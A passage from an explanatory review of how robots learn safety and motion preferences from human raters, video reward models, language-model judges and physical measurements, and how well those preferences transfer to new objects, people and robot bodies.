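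They then used Robometer to train a physical Franka arm and tested each finished policy in 20 trials. On a one-stage task, success rose from 20 to 85 per cent within 45 minutes of practice. Success reached 55 per cent with RoboReward, a rival reward model, though chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 12. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20 to 70 per cent with Robometer and didn't rise with RoboReward, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

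RoboReward often gave full marks when the arm had picked up the wrong object. The same scores determined when an attempt ended, so a scoring mistake rewarded the wrong action and ended the attempt before the arm could correct it.

### How far to trust a video judge

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) introduced the model of the same name and also tested 22 models as judges. Each model watched 2,831 recordings of real robots and scored the outcome from 1, for no success, to 5, for perfect completion. Compared with human-checked scores, the larger version of RoboReward was wrong by an average of 0.67 points, GPT-5 by 0.81 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, by 0.91. Always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2 if the five scores were equally common, and the two weakest models did worse than that.

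The judges' errors varied widely between robots and scenes. GPT-5's average error was 0.28 on one set of recordings and 1.37 on another, and RoboReward's reached 1.39 on a two-armed robot. So a developer can't assume that a judge with a good overall score will work on a particular robot. The general models in this test date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Lee and colleagues also trained a small physical arm with rewards from a person or from one of two automatic judges. These are the success rates over 20 trials.

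| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, larger version | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The person's answers gave the best results on both tasks, even though the person only said whether each attempt had succeeded and the automatic judges gave scores from 1 to 5. Chance would produce the gap between 75 and 50 per cent about one time in five, so the trials don't settle whether the person was better than RoboReward. They do show that a poor judge can waste almost the whole training run.

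The scoring rubric also limits what these judges can learn about safety, because it requires them to consider only the final state. If the arm knocks over a glass while putting a mug in the sink as instructed, the attempt can still score 5.

### A language model in the rater's place

A large general model can also choose between motions, as a human rater would. *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Waymo's dataset of rare driving situations. Its driving model generated 12 possible paths for each scene. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received camera images from the previous four seconds, the car's speed and route, and 12 maps, each showing one path. The prompt had Gemini consider the important objects, their likely movements and the risks before choosing a path.

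Each choice makes 11 pairs, with the chosen path preferred to each of the others. Training then uses direct optimisation on these pairs, with the loss

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

where π is the probability the model gives a path, π_ref is the probability it gave before this training, σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley-Terry model and β controls how strongly changes count. At the start nothing has changed and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If β is 1 and training makes the chosen path 1.5 times as probable and the rejected path half as probable, the loss falls to 0.29.

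Xu, Jerfel and colleagues call Gemini's choices a high-quality proxy for human preference, but the evidence is thin. On Waymo's Rater Feedback Score, Gemini's choices averaged 7.30 over the 479 test scenes, compared with 7.23 for the path the driving model considered most likely, a gain of 0.96 per cent. Always taking the path in the middle of the 12 scored 7.29. The average over all 12 paths was 7.08, so Gemini did better than random choice but no better than a rule that ignores the scene. These scores also don't measure how often a person would have picked the same path.

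Gemini's choices were more useful for training.

| Training | Rater Feedback Score |
|---|---|
| Original driving model | 7.29 |
| Gemini's choices alone | 7.44 |
| Copying people's top-rated path | 7.84 |
| Copying, then people's preferences | 8.01 |
| Copying, then Gemini's choices | 8.16 |

The reported gain of 11.9 per cent is the difference between the first and last rows, and 63 per cent of it came from copying paths that people had rated highly. Gemini's choices then added 0.32 points and people's preferences added 0.17. Gemini supplied 11 pairs per scene and the raters only three, so its larger gain doesn't show that it judges driving better than people. The policy trained on people's preferences also stayed closer to the top-rated path, averaging 2.67 metres from it compared with 2.88. A fairer test would have people choose from the same 12 paths as Gemini.

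No car followed any of these paths, and unsafe motions can get high rater scores. In one of the paper's illustrated scenes, a pedestrian has almost finished crossing the road. The earlier models plan cautiously, while the one trained on Gemini's choices makes faster progress, which the paper presents as an improvement. The faster plan may be better, but a test without a moving pedestrian can't confirm that.

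### Finished, but not safely

All these judges could approve a motion that finishes the task and does damage on the way. To find out how often this happens, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, measured simulated robots against eight conditions. Three limit contact force to 200 newtons, about the weight of a 20-kilogram object: between the arm and furniture, between a held object and furniture, and across all the contacts they recorded. The others cover

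- moving a nearby object by more than 5 millimetres
- tilting a carried object by more than 15 degrees
- letting a held object slip by 2 centimetres
- using more than 87 newton-metres of torque at a joint
- letting the arm touch itself

A condition applies only where it makes sense. For example, the tilt limit doesn't apply when the task is to slide a bottle into a wine rack. An attempt counts as unsafe if it breaks any condition that applies, even briefly.

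On tabletop tasks, 15 policies had average success rates above 90 per cent, yet 18 to 28 per cent of their attempts were unsafe. Their published averages imply that about 17 to 25 per cent of successful attempts were unsafe. On harder kitchen tasks, the unsafe share of successful attempts ranged from 38 to 56 per cent across nine policies. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the most kitchen successes, completing 82 per cent of attempts, but ranked sixth for safety.

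Successful attempts still tend to be safer. Across 18,000 attempts, 22 per cent of successes broke a safety condition, compared with 58 per cent of failures. Rewarding success may therefore remove some dangerous behaviour, such as flailing or dropping things, but leave the rest.

"Unsafe" covers anything from nudging a salt shaker by 6 millimetres to hitting a shelf with 500 newtons. In one kitchen task, every success by every policy broke a condition, which may mean that the limits don't suit the task. Fan and colleagues found that moderate changes to the limits had little effect on how the policies ranked, but the percentages themselves depend on the limits. They also caution that simulated contact forces can be inaccurate. In a small test on a physical arm, which covered two kinds of violation, 4 of 26 successes were unsafe, which is consistent with a true rate of about 6 to 34 per cent.

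Excessive force usually lasted a single control step on the tabletop tasks. An automatic judge watching video would probably miss it, and a person might too, since most raters who used plain videos in the FARPLS test overlooked contact force. Tilted and displaced objects stayed that way for much longer, so either kind of judge could notice them if asked about more than success.

Measurements can also replace raters in training. Fan and colleagues ran one policy 1,600 times and made 607 pairs of successful attempts. Both attempts in a pair began from the same position, but one was safe and the other unsafe. Training on these pairs raised the share of safe attempts from 85.0 to 90.8 per cent, averaged over three training runs. The success rate fell slightly, from 99.5 to 98.7 per cent. Training on success labels couldn't have produced this improvement in safety, because both attempts in every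 pair had succeeded.

### What each judge can and can't do

| | People comparing motions | Success and time | General reward model | Language model choosing | Physical measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Seconds or minutes per judgment | One label per attempt | None per motion | None per motion | Installing sensors and setting limits |
| Density of signal | One answer or a few per pair | Every step | Every frame | One choice per scene | Every step |
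| Unstated hazards | Anything a rater notices | Only those that count as failure | Few, because training concerns task progress | Some visible ones | None |
| Ways of being gamed | Motions that look good on camera | Fast, rough success | A wrong action that looks like success | Paths that look good on a map | Harm just inside a limit or outside the sensors' reach |
| Who can give a reason | The rater | The person who labelled the outcome | Nobody, though engineers can inspect the scores | The model, though its stated reason may not explain its choice | The engineer who set the limit |

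The last row matters when a robot has learned something odd. Raters explained in interviews why they changed their minds about a knocked-over can, and Gemini's written reasoning can help in a similar way. In one example from *VL-DPO*, Gemini lists construction workers and a narrowing lane among the risks, then recommends keeping the same speed. An engineer can read that reasoning and disagree with it, but can't be sure that the listed reasons led to the choice.

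People are most valuable for hazards that nobody has listed. A rater who sees an arm swing a knife past a child can judge it unsafe without a rule about knives. In the head-to-head test on arm tasks, policies trained on criteria that raters chose or answered also did better than policies that copied successful attempts. A household may care about things that no general reward model has learned, such as keeping wet cups off a wooden table.

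Automatic judges work best when the question is clear and has to be answered thousands of times. Fan and colleagues rescored the same attempts under several sets of limits. At ten seconds per attempt, a person would need 50 hours to judge 18,000 attempts for each new set. Measurement also doesn't depend on the camera angle, which misled raters into thinking the simulated hand was grasping an object.

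If a hazard can be measured directly, as distance often can, the automatic judge should use that measurement to determine whether a motion broke the limit. A laser scanner avoids the errors people make when they get tired or misjudge depth. People are still needed to decide whether a given distance, such as 0.3 metres, is too close, and to notice hazards the scanner misses, such as a glass wall.

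### Having people check a sample

A developer can let software judge every pair of motions and ask people to check some of its answers. If the software has labelled 10,000 pairs, checking them all at ten seconds each would take about 28 hours, while checking 400 at random would take just over an hour. If people disagree with the software on 48 of the 400, the disagreement rate is about 12 per cent, give or take 3 percentage points. Two people would also disagree on some pairs, so a second person should judge part of the same sample to show how much of that 12 per cent is ordinary difference of opinion.

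Random checks catch common mistakes but often miss rare ones. If one motion in 1,000 contains a serious hazard, a random sample of 400 motions has only a 33 per cent chance of including at least one. People's time is better spent on motions where two automatic judges disagree or a sensor reading comes close to a limit, with a smaller random sample to catch mistakes that both judges share.

People who check the scores in training data need to watch the whole motion and say whether anything in it was unsafe. For the RoboReward benchmark, human checkers confirmed that each score matched the final state. A checker who did the same with training data would approve full marks for an arm that knocked over a glass on its way to the sink.

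## Carrying learned preferences to new objects, tasks and robots

A household that has taught a robot to keep a knife away from people will expect it to be as careful with scissors, without anyone having to judge more motions. Whether the robot does so depends on what changes between training and use.

| What changes | Example | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Object or surroundings | Scissors instead of a knife, or a different kitchen | The properties that matter, and the robot's ability to detect them |
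| Task | Handing over a knife instead of putting it away | The reasons for preferring one motion to another |
| Person | A guest instead of the owner | Which motions people prefer |
| Robot body | A heavier arm, or two arms instead of one | A description of motion that fits both robots |
| Simulation or recordings to hardware | A real kitchen instead of a simulated one | What the robot senses, and how it responds to commands |

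### A knife at the checkout

Researchers at Cornell University tested whether learned preferences transfer to new objects and surroundings. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013), users trained a two-armed Baxter robot to move groceries across a checkout. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) added household tasks on another robot, the PR2.

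A path planner generates several motions, and software ranks them by its current estimate of the user's preferences. The user watches them in ranked order in a simulator and clicks on the first one that is better than the top-ranked motion. The user can also hold Baxter's wrist, which makes the arm feel weightless, and move one point on its path. PR2 users dragged the point on a screen. The corrected motion only has to be better than the one proposed.

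Tech Briefs' video of the Cornell work, *Robot Learns Context-Driven User Preferences & How to Safely Handle a Knife*, shows Baxter at first passing a knife very close to a man at the checkout. The user moves the arm away from him in the first round, picks the motion ranked third in the second round, and rotates the knife in the third round. Baxter then keeps the knife at a distance, and in new surroundings it avoids pointing the knife at people or delicate objects. The video is a demonstration and includes no count of successes and failures.

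The learned preferences could carry over to new objects because the software scored motions by the properties of objects. It added up features of the motion, each multiplied by a learned weight. Seventy-five features described the arm's posture, how the held object tilted and shook, and its distance from nearby surfaces and from the goal. Others described pairs of objects, using six properties (heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid and electronic). Each pairing of a property of the held object with a property of a nearby object had four weights, three for distance in different directions and one for whether the nearby object was directly underneath, for a total of 144.

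After each correction, the software updates the weights by a simple rule:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \phi(\text{corrected}) - \phi(\text{proposed})$$

Here φ is the list of features. Suppose the robot plans to carry a bowl of water 0.1 metres from a laptop, and the user moves the path to 0.4 metres away. If we consider only that distance, the weight for keeping liquids away from electronics rises by 0.3. Because this weight covers liquids and electronics in general, it also applies to a cup of tea near a phone.

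Jain and colleagues assumed that the robot already knew every object's properties. In a real kitchen, recognition software would have to supply them. If it didn't label a vase as fragile, corrections about egg cartons wouldn't protect the vase.

### What the Cornell guarantee covers

Jain and colleagues also proved a limit on the robot's average regret, which is the gap between the user's score for the best motion and for the motion the robot proposed:

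$$\text{average regret} \le \frac{2C\lVert w^*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t$$

T is the number of rounds, w* is the user's true set of weights, and C is the largest possible size of the feature list. α is the share of the gap that a correction is expected to close, and ξ measures how far a correction falls short of that.

Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the first term. If corrections close a tenth of the gap instead of half, the limit is five times as high. The second term shrinks if shortfalls become rare, but it stays high if a user keeps correcting in the wrong direction.

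The guarantee holds even if the objects and tasks change every round, provided that one set of weights describes what the user wants in all of them. But it covers only average performance, so a robot could carry 99 knives well, pass the hundredth close to someone's face, and still meet the guarantee.

### Unseen objects and surroundings

The researchers tested the method on 16 checkout tasks and 35 household tasks, using 3,400 motions that experts had rated from 1 to 5. One measure divides the rating of the robot's top-ranked motion by the best rating available. If the robot chooses a motion rated 4 when one rated 5 is available, it scores 0.8. The scores are averages over 20 rounds of feedback, with the robot learning each task from scratch.

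| Method | Checkout, all tasks | Checkout, near people | Household, all tasks | Household, near people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path planner alone | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Hand-written preferences | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Learned from corrections | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The hand-written preferences, such as keeping a glass of water upright, hardly helped when the robot carried something sharp, hot or wet near a person.

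Jain and colleagues trained the robot on similar tasks first and then changed the object, the surroundings or both. The trained robot initially did better than an untrained one in all three cases, though changing both was hardest. With more feedback the untrained robot caught up, so the earlier training saved effort without improving the final result. A model trained on the experts' ratings of other tasks also started well on new ones, but learning from corrections gave better results after about five rounds.

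### Adapting a reward model with a few choices

The Cornell researchers designed their features by hand. A neural network can learn its own, but it needs many more comparisons. PEBBLE, an earlier method, needed up to 50,000 for some simulated arm tasks. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) reduced that number by training the reward model on other tasks first.

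A single model fitted to all the earlier tasks would have to compromise, since some reward opening a thing and others reward closing it. Hejna and Sadigh instead looked for a starting point from which a few small updates would suit any of them. They used an algorithm called MAML, which repeats the step

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\,\nabla_\theta \sum_i L\big(\theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, D_i),\; D_i\big)$$

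Here θ is the network's weights, D_i is the set of comparisons for earlier task i, L is the Bradley-Terry loss, and η and β are step sizes. The inner part makes one update on task i. The outer part moves the starting point to lower the loss after that update. On a new task, the software adapts the model to the first few answers. Each time more answers arrive, it returns to the starting point and adapts again using all the answers so far.

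On six new simulated tasks, this method used between 200 and 2,500 comparisons, a twentieth of the number used with PEBBLE, and reached success rates near 100 per cent on almost all the tasks. PEBBLE failed when limited to the reduced number of comparisons.

Software, not people, produced these answers, using the reward formulas that came with the tasks. The earlier training covered ten tasks with 25 variations each and 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million in total. At three seconds per comparison, people would need 1,250 hours. The 20-fold saving therefore applies only to the new task, after engineers have written rewards for ten others. People might also disagree with the formulas, as they did in *Residual Reward Models* when a high-scoring motion looked clumsy.

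Hejna and Sadigh did use human raters in simulation. One person, who already knew the method and the tasks, answered 36 to 100 questions per task, in sessions of 22 minutes to an hour. With 64 answers, the adapted model trained an arm to close a window, which PEBBLE couldn't do. The model did less well at training the arm to close a door, because earlier tasks had taught it to reward grasping the handle first, when slamming the arm into the door was enough. Most households would probably prefer that the robot use the handle, but this shows that a learned preference can carry over to a task that doesn't need it.

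Three more people each gave 48 answers on a simple reaching task. Performance began to fall when fewer than about 75 per cent of a rater's answers matched the hidden formula. Some questions were hard to answer because the software chose pairs on which several reward models disagreed, and these often looked identical. The researchers added a "skip" option and more randomly chosen pairs.

For the physical test, the researchers trained policies in simulation and ran them on a Franka arm. The arm had to reach a point or push a block to a goal that wasn't used in training.

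| Task | Average miss, adapted model | Average miss, PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching, goal 1 | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm |
| Reaching, goal 2 | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm |
| Pushing, goal 1 | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm |
| Pushing, goal 2 | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm |

The adapted model did better each time, but its average miss was always larger than the researchers' limit for success, which was 2.5 centimetres for reaching and 5 for pushing. The experiment used new goals for the same tasks, and the comparisons again came from a formula rather than from people. It is therefore not evidence that human choices about one task can train a physical arm to do another.

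### Forgetting the original task

Later methods adapt existing models to a person's preferred style. Fine-tuning a reward model on only a few answers can make it worse at judging the original task. For example, if a model already judges accurately how well a robot arm sets down plates, fine-tuning it on a user's 80 comparisons about moving slowly can make it worse at recognising a correctly placed plate. *FLoRA* (2025) addresses this by learning the new preference as a compact adjustment instead of retraining the whole model, often from fewer than 100 human preferences.

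*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a method that needs no preference labels on the new task. A model first learns from labelled earlier tasks both to act in a requested style and to recognise the style of a demonstration. It then labels demonstrations of the new task and trains on them. Across five kinds of preference in simulation, 96.4 per cent of its labels were correct, and the policy followed the requested preference 24.4 percentage points more often than after ordinary fine-tuning. The method also transferred preferences between types of task on a physical robot, in one of the few hardware tests of this kind. However, it works from a fixed list of preferences, mostly with two options each. Somebody also has to demonstrate the preferred behaviour on the new task, because the model has no careful demonstrations to label if all of them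 are careless.

General reward models such as *ReWiND* (2025) have also trained real robot arms on unseen tasks, but they measure progress on the task and don't predict which of two successful motions a person would prefer.

### The red box and the large box

Transfer often fails because the reward model learned to reward a feature that merely accompanied the preferred motions. Hwang and colleagues give the example of an arm that should pick up a box large enough to hold toys. In every comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue, and the rater prefers the motion that picks up the large one.

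Suppose the reward adds a points if the box is large and b points if it is red. The chosen motion scores a + b and the rejected one scores 0, so the choices reveal only the sum. If the sum is 3, the model predicts every recorded choice with 95 per cent confidence, however the points are divided. The division matters when the arm sees a large blue box beside a small red one:

| Points for size | Points for colour | Predicted chance that the rater prefers the large blue box |
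|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 95% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 5% |

More comparisons of the same two boxes wouldn't help. The Cornell robot couldn't have made this mistake, because colour wasn't among its features, but a neural network that learns its own features could.

Hwang and colleagues tested this with simulated cubes, swapping the colours after training. After ordinary training on the picking task, a reward model that received each cube's size and colour as numbers was 54 per cent accurate on the swapped cubes, little better than guessing. With camera images instead, accuracy was 17 per cent, so its choices depended mostly on colour.

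### How a reason separates size from colour

The remedy is to have the rater add a reason, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the sentence into a list of numbers, u, which represents a direction. Software then splits the description of each motion, φ, into a part along that direction and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\text{reason}} = \frac{\phi \cdot u}{\lVert u \rVert^2}\,u, \qquad \phi_{\text{rest}} = \phi - \phi_{\text{reason}}$$

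Each part contributes a share of the reward. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the reason's share alone. One version also penalises the squared difference between the two motions' remaining shares, so that those shares can't explain the choice.

The sentence alone wouldn't be enough, because the network could link "larger" to redness instead of size. So the researchers trained on several tasks together. The larger cube was red when the arm had to pick it up and blue when the arm had to place it in a bin. Without reasons, a network can learn to prefer red for picking and blue for placing. But the reason is the same for both tasks, and size, unlike colour, fits it in both.

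The table gives the average accuracy after the colour swap.

| Training | Choices only | Choices with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, sizes and colours as numbers | 71.0% | 88.0% |
| Four tasks, sizes and colours as numbers | 86.4% | 87.8% |
| Two tasks, camera images | 42.0% | 84.7% |
| Four tasks, camera images | 70.5% | 98.5% |

With four tasks and numerical inputs, reasons added little because the greater variety of tasks had already removed most of the confusion. They helped far more with camera images, the usual input for large robot policies. With two tasks and numerical inputs, adding reasons raised accuracy on picking from 57 to 73 per cent, while collecting ten times as many comparisons without reasons raised it only to 69 per cent. Doing both raised it to 91 per cent. Raters may not have to explain every choice, since accuracy on picking was 78 per cent when only a quarter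 of the pairs had a reason and 82 per cent when all of them did.

Transfer to a new task was weaker. Hwang and colleagues trained a reward model on pushing an object, pushing it round a wall, and lifting it over a wall, then tested it on lifting without a wall. It judged 55 per cent of pairs correctly without reasons and up to 66 per cent with them. Even so, policies trained with these rewards succeeded up to twice as often as the alternatives. The reward model had also performed poorly on lifting over the wall during training, so it had learned little that could transfer.

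All these tests were in simulation, and software generated both the preferences and the reasons. Real raters may give vague reasons, such as "it looks better", or mention speed when the distance from a child bothered them. A wrong reason could be worse than none, because this training is designed to ignore whatever the reason leaves out.

### Other people's preferences

In a small study of checkout tasks, a robot's motions suited other people almost as well as the person who had taught them. Five students each trained the Cornell Baxter on ten tasks, taking about five and a half minutes per task, then rated their own and each other's motions from 1 to 5. Jain and colleagues report an average difference of 0.6 points, regardless of direction, and conclude that preferences varied only slightly. On average, the students gave their own motions 3.8 and other people's 3.6, and two of the five preferred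 other people's. Five students can't represent the public, however, and the PR2 study had only two users.

People can differ more when asked about particular hazards. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), 12 participants described how a robot arm's distance from people and from a stove should depend on the situation. Six gave the same general answer about people, two shared a variation of it, and four had preferences of their own. Seven agreed about the stove and five differed. One participant didn't mind where the arm went once the stove was off, while another still wanted it to stay away from the space directly above the stove.

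Combining everyone's answers hides such differences. If 70 per cent of people always prefer a wide detour round the stove and the rest always prefer a direct path, the Bradley-Terry formula scores the detour 0.85 points higher, and the robot takes it for everyone. One indecisive person who chose the detour 70 per cent of the time would produce the same gap in scores.

According to *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), most studies of preference-based reinforcement learning treat all answers as if they came from one kind of rater. Even studies that question several people usually combine their answers to train a single policy. The paper proposes learning a set of representative rewards from diverse users instead. For *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for personalised arm movements, 15 people rated whether its preferences are plausible in a home, but the paper cautions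 that these ratings don't replace larger studies or tests on real robots. There is still almost no evidence from real robots on whether preferences learned from one group of people satisfy another.

### Other robot bodies

When two robots have different joints, preferences about one robot's joint movements don't apply directly to the other. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) used preferences about a simulated one-legged hopper to train a two-legged walker. The researchers matched the joints by hand, treating each of the walker's legs as the hopper's only leg. They call these assumptions physically unrealistic, but the walker scored only a few points lower than when it was trained on preferences about its own movements.

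*PrefO2O* (2026) compares motions using learned factors that have the same meaning on both robots, so no one has to match joints by hand. On simulated arm tasks, the method's performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points when the robot's body changed.

Tests of transfer on physical robots have mostly used demonstrations. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), researchers recorded 400 demonstrations of a UR5 arm clearing a table, about seven and a half hours of data, and used them to train a policy for an ARX arm. The data helped, but less than demonstrations recorded on the ARX itself. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test with people's comparisons on two physical arms.

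Learned preferences transfer more easily between mobile robots, because a path across the floor is much the same for any of them. The people who rated paths for *CHOP* saw images recorded by other robots, and their choices still improved a quadruped's navigation.

A preference learned on one robot could be wrong for another, even if the second can copy the first one's movements exactly. Suppose raters accept a 5-kilogram arm that passes them at 0.5 metres per second. A 20-kilogram arm on the same path at the same speed has four times the kinetic energy, so the same people might want it to slow down or keep further away.

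### From simulation or recordings to hardware

The Franka results reflect sensing errors as well as errors in the learned reward, so the robot can miss a goal even when the reward model matches what people want. Hejna and Sadigh trained the policies with random errors of about a millimetre in the measured positions. On the real table, two cameras tracked the block, and the researchers think the tracking was less accurate on one side. That would help explain why the average miss was 18.8 centimetres at one goal and 5.6 at the other.

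The quadruped trained on recorded images provides better evidence. Human choices improved its navigation on hardware, although fewer near-collisions on the recordings didn't guarantee fewer in real runs.

People's preferences can also change when they see the physical robot. In the quadruped study by Cosner and colleagues, the user ended up with smaller safety margins outdoors than in simulation.
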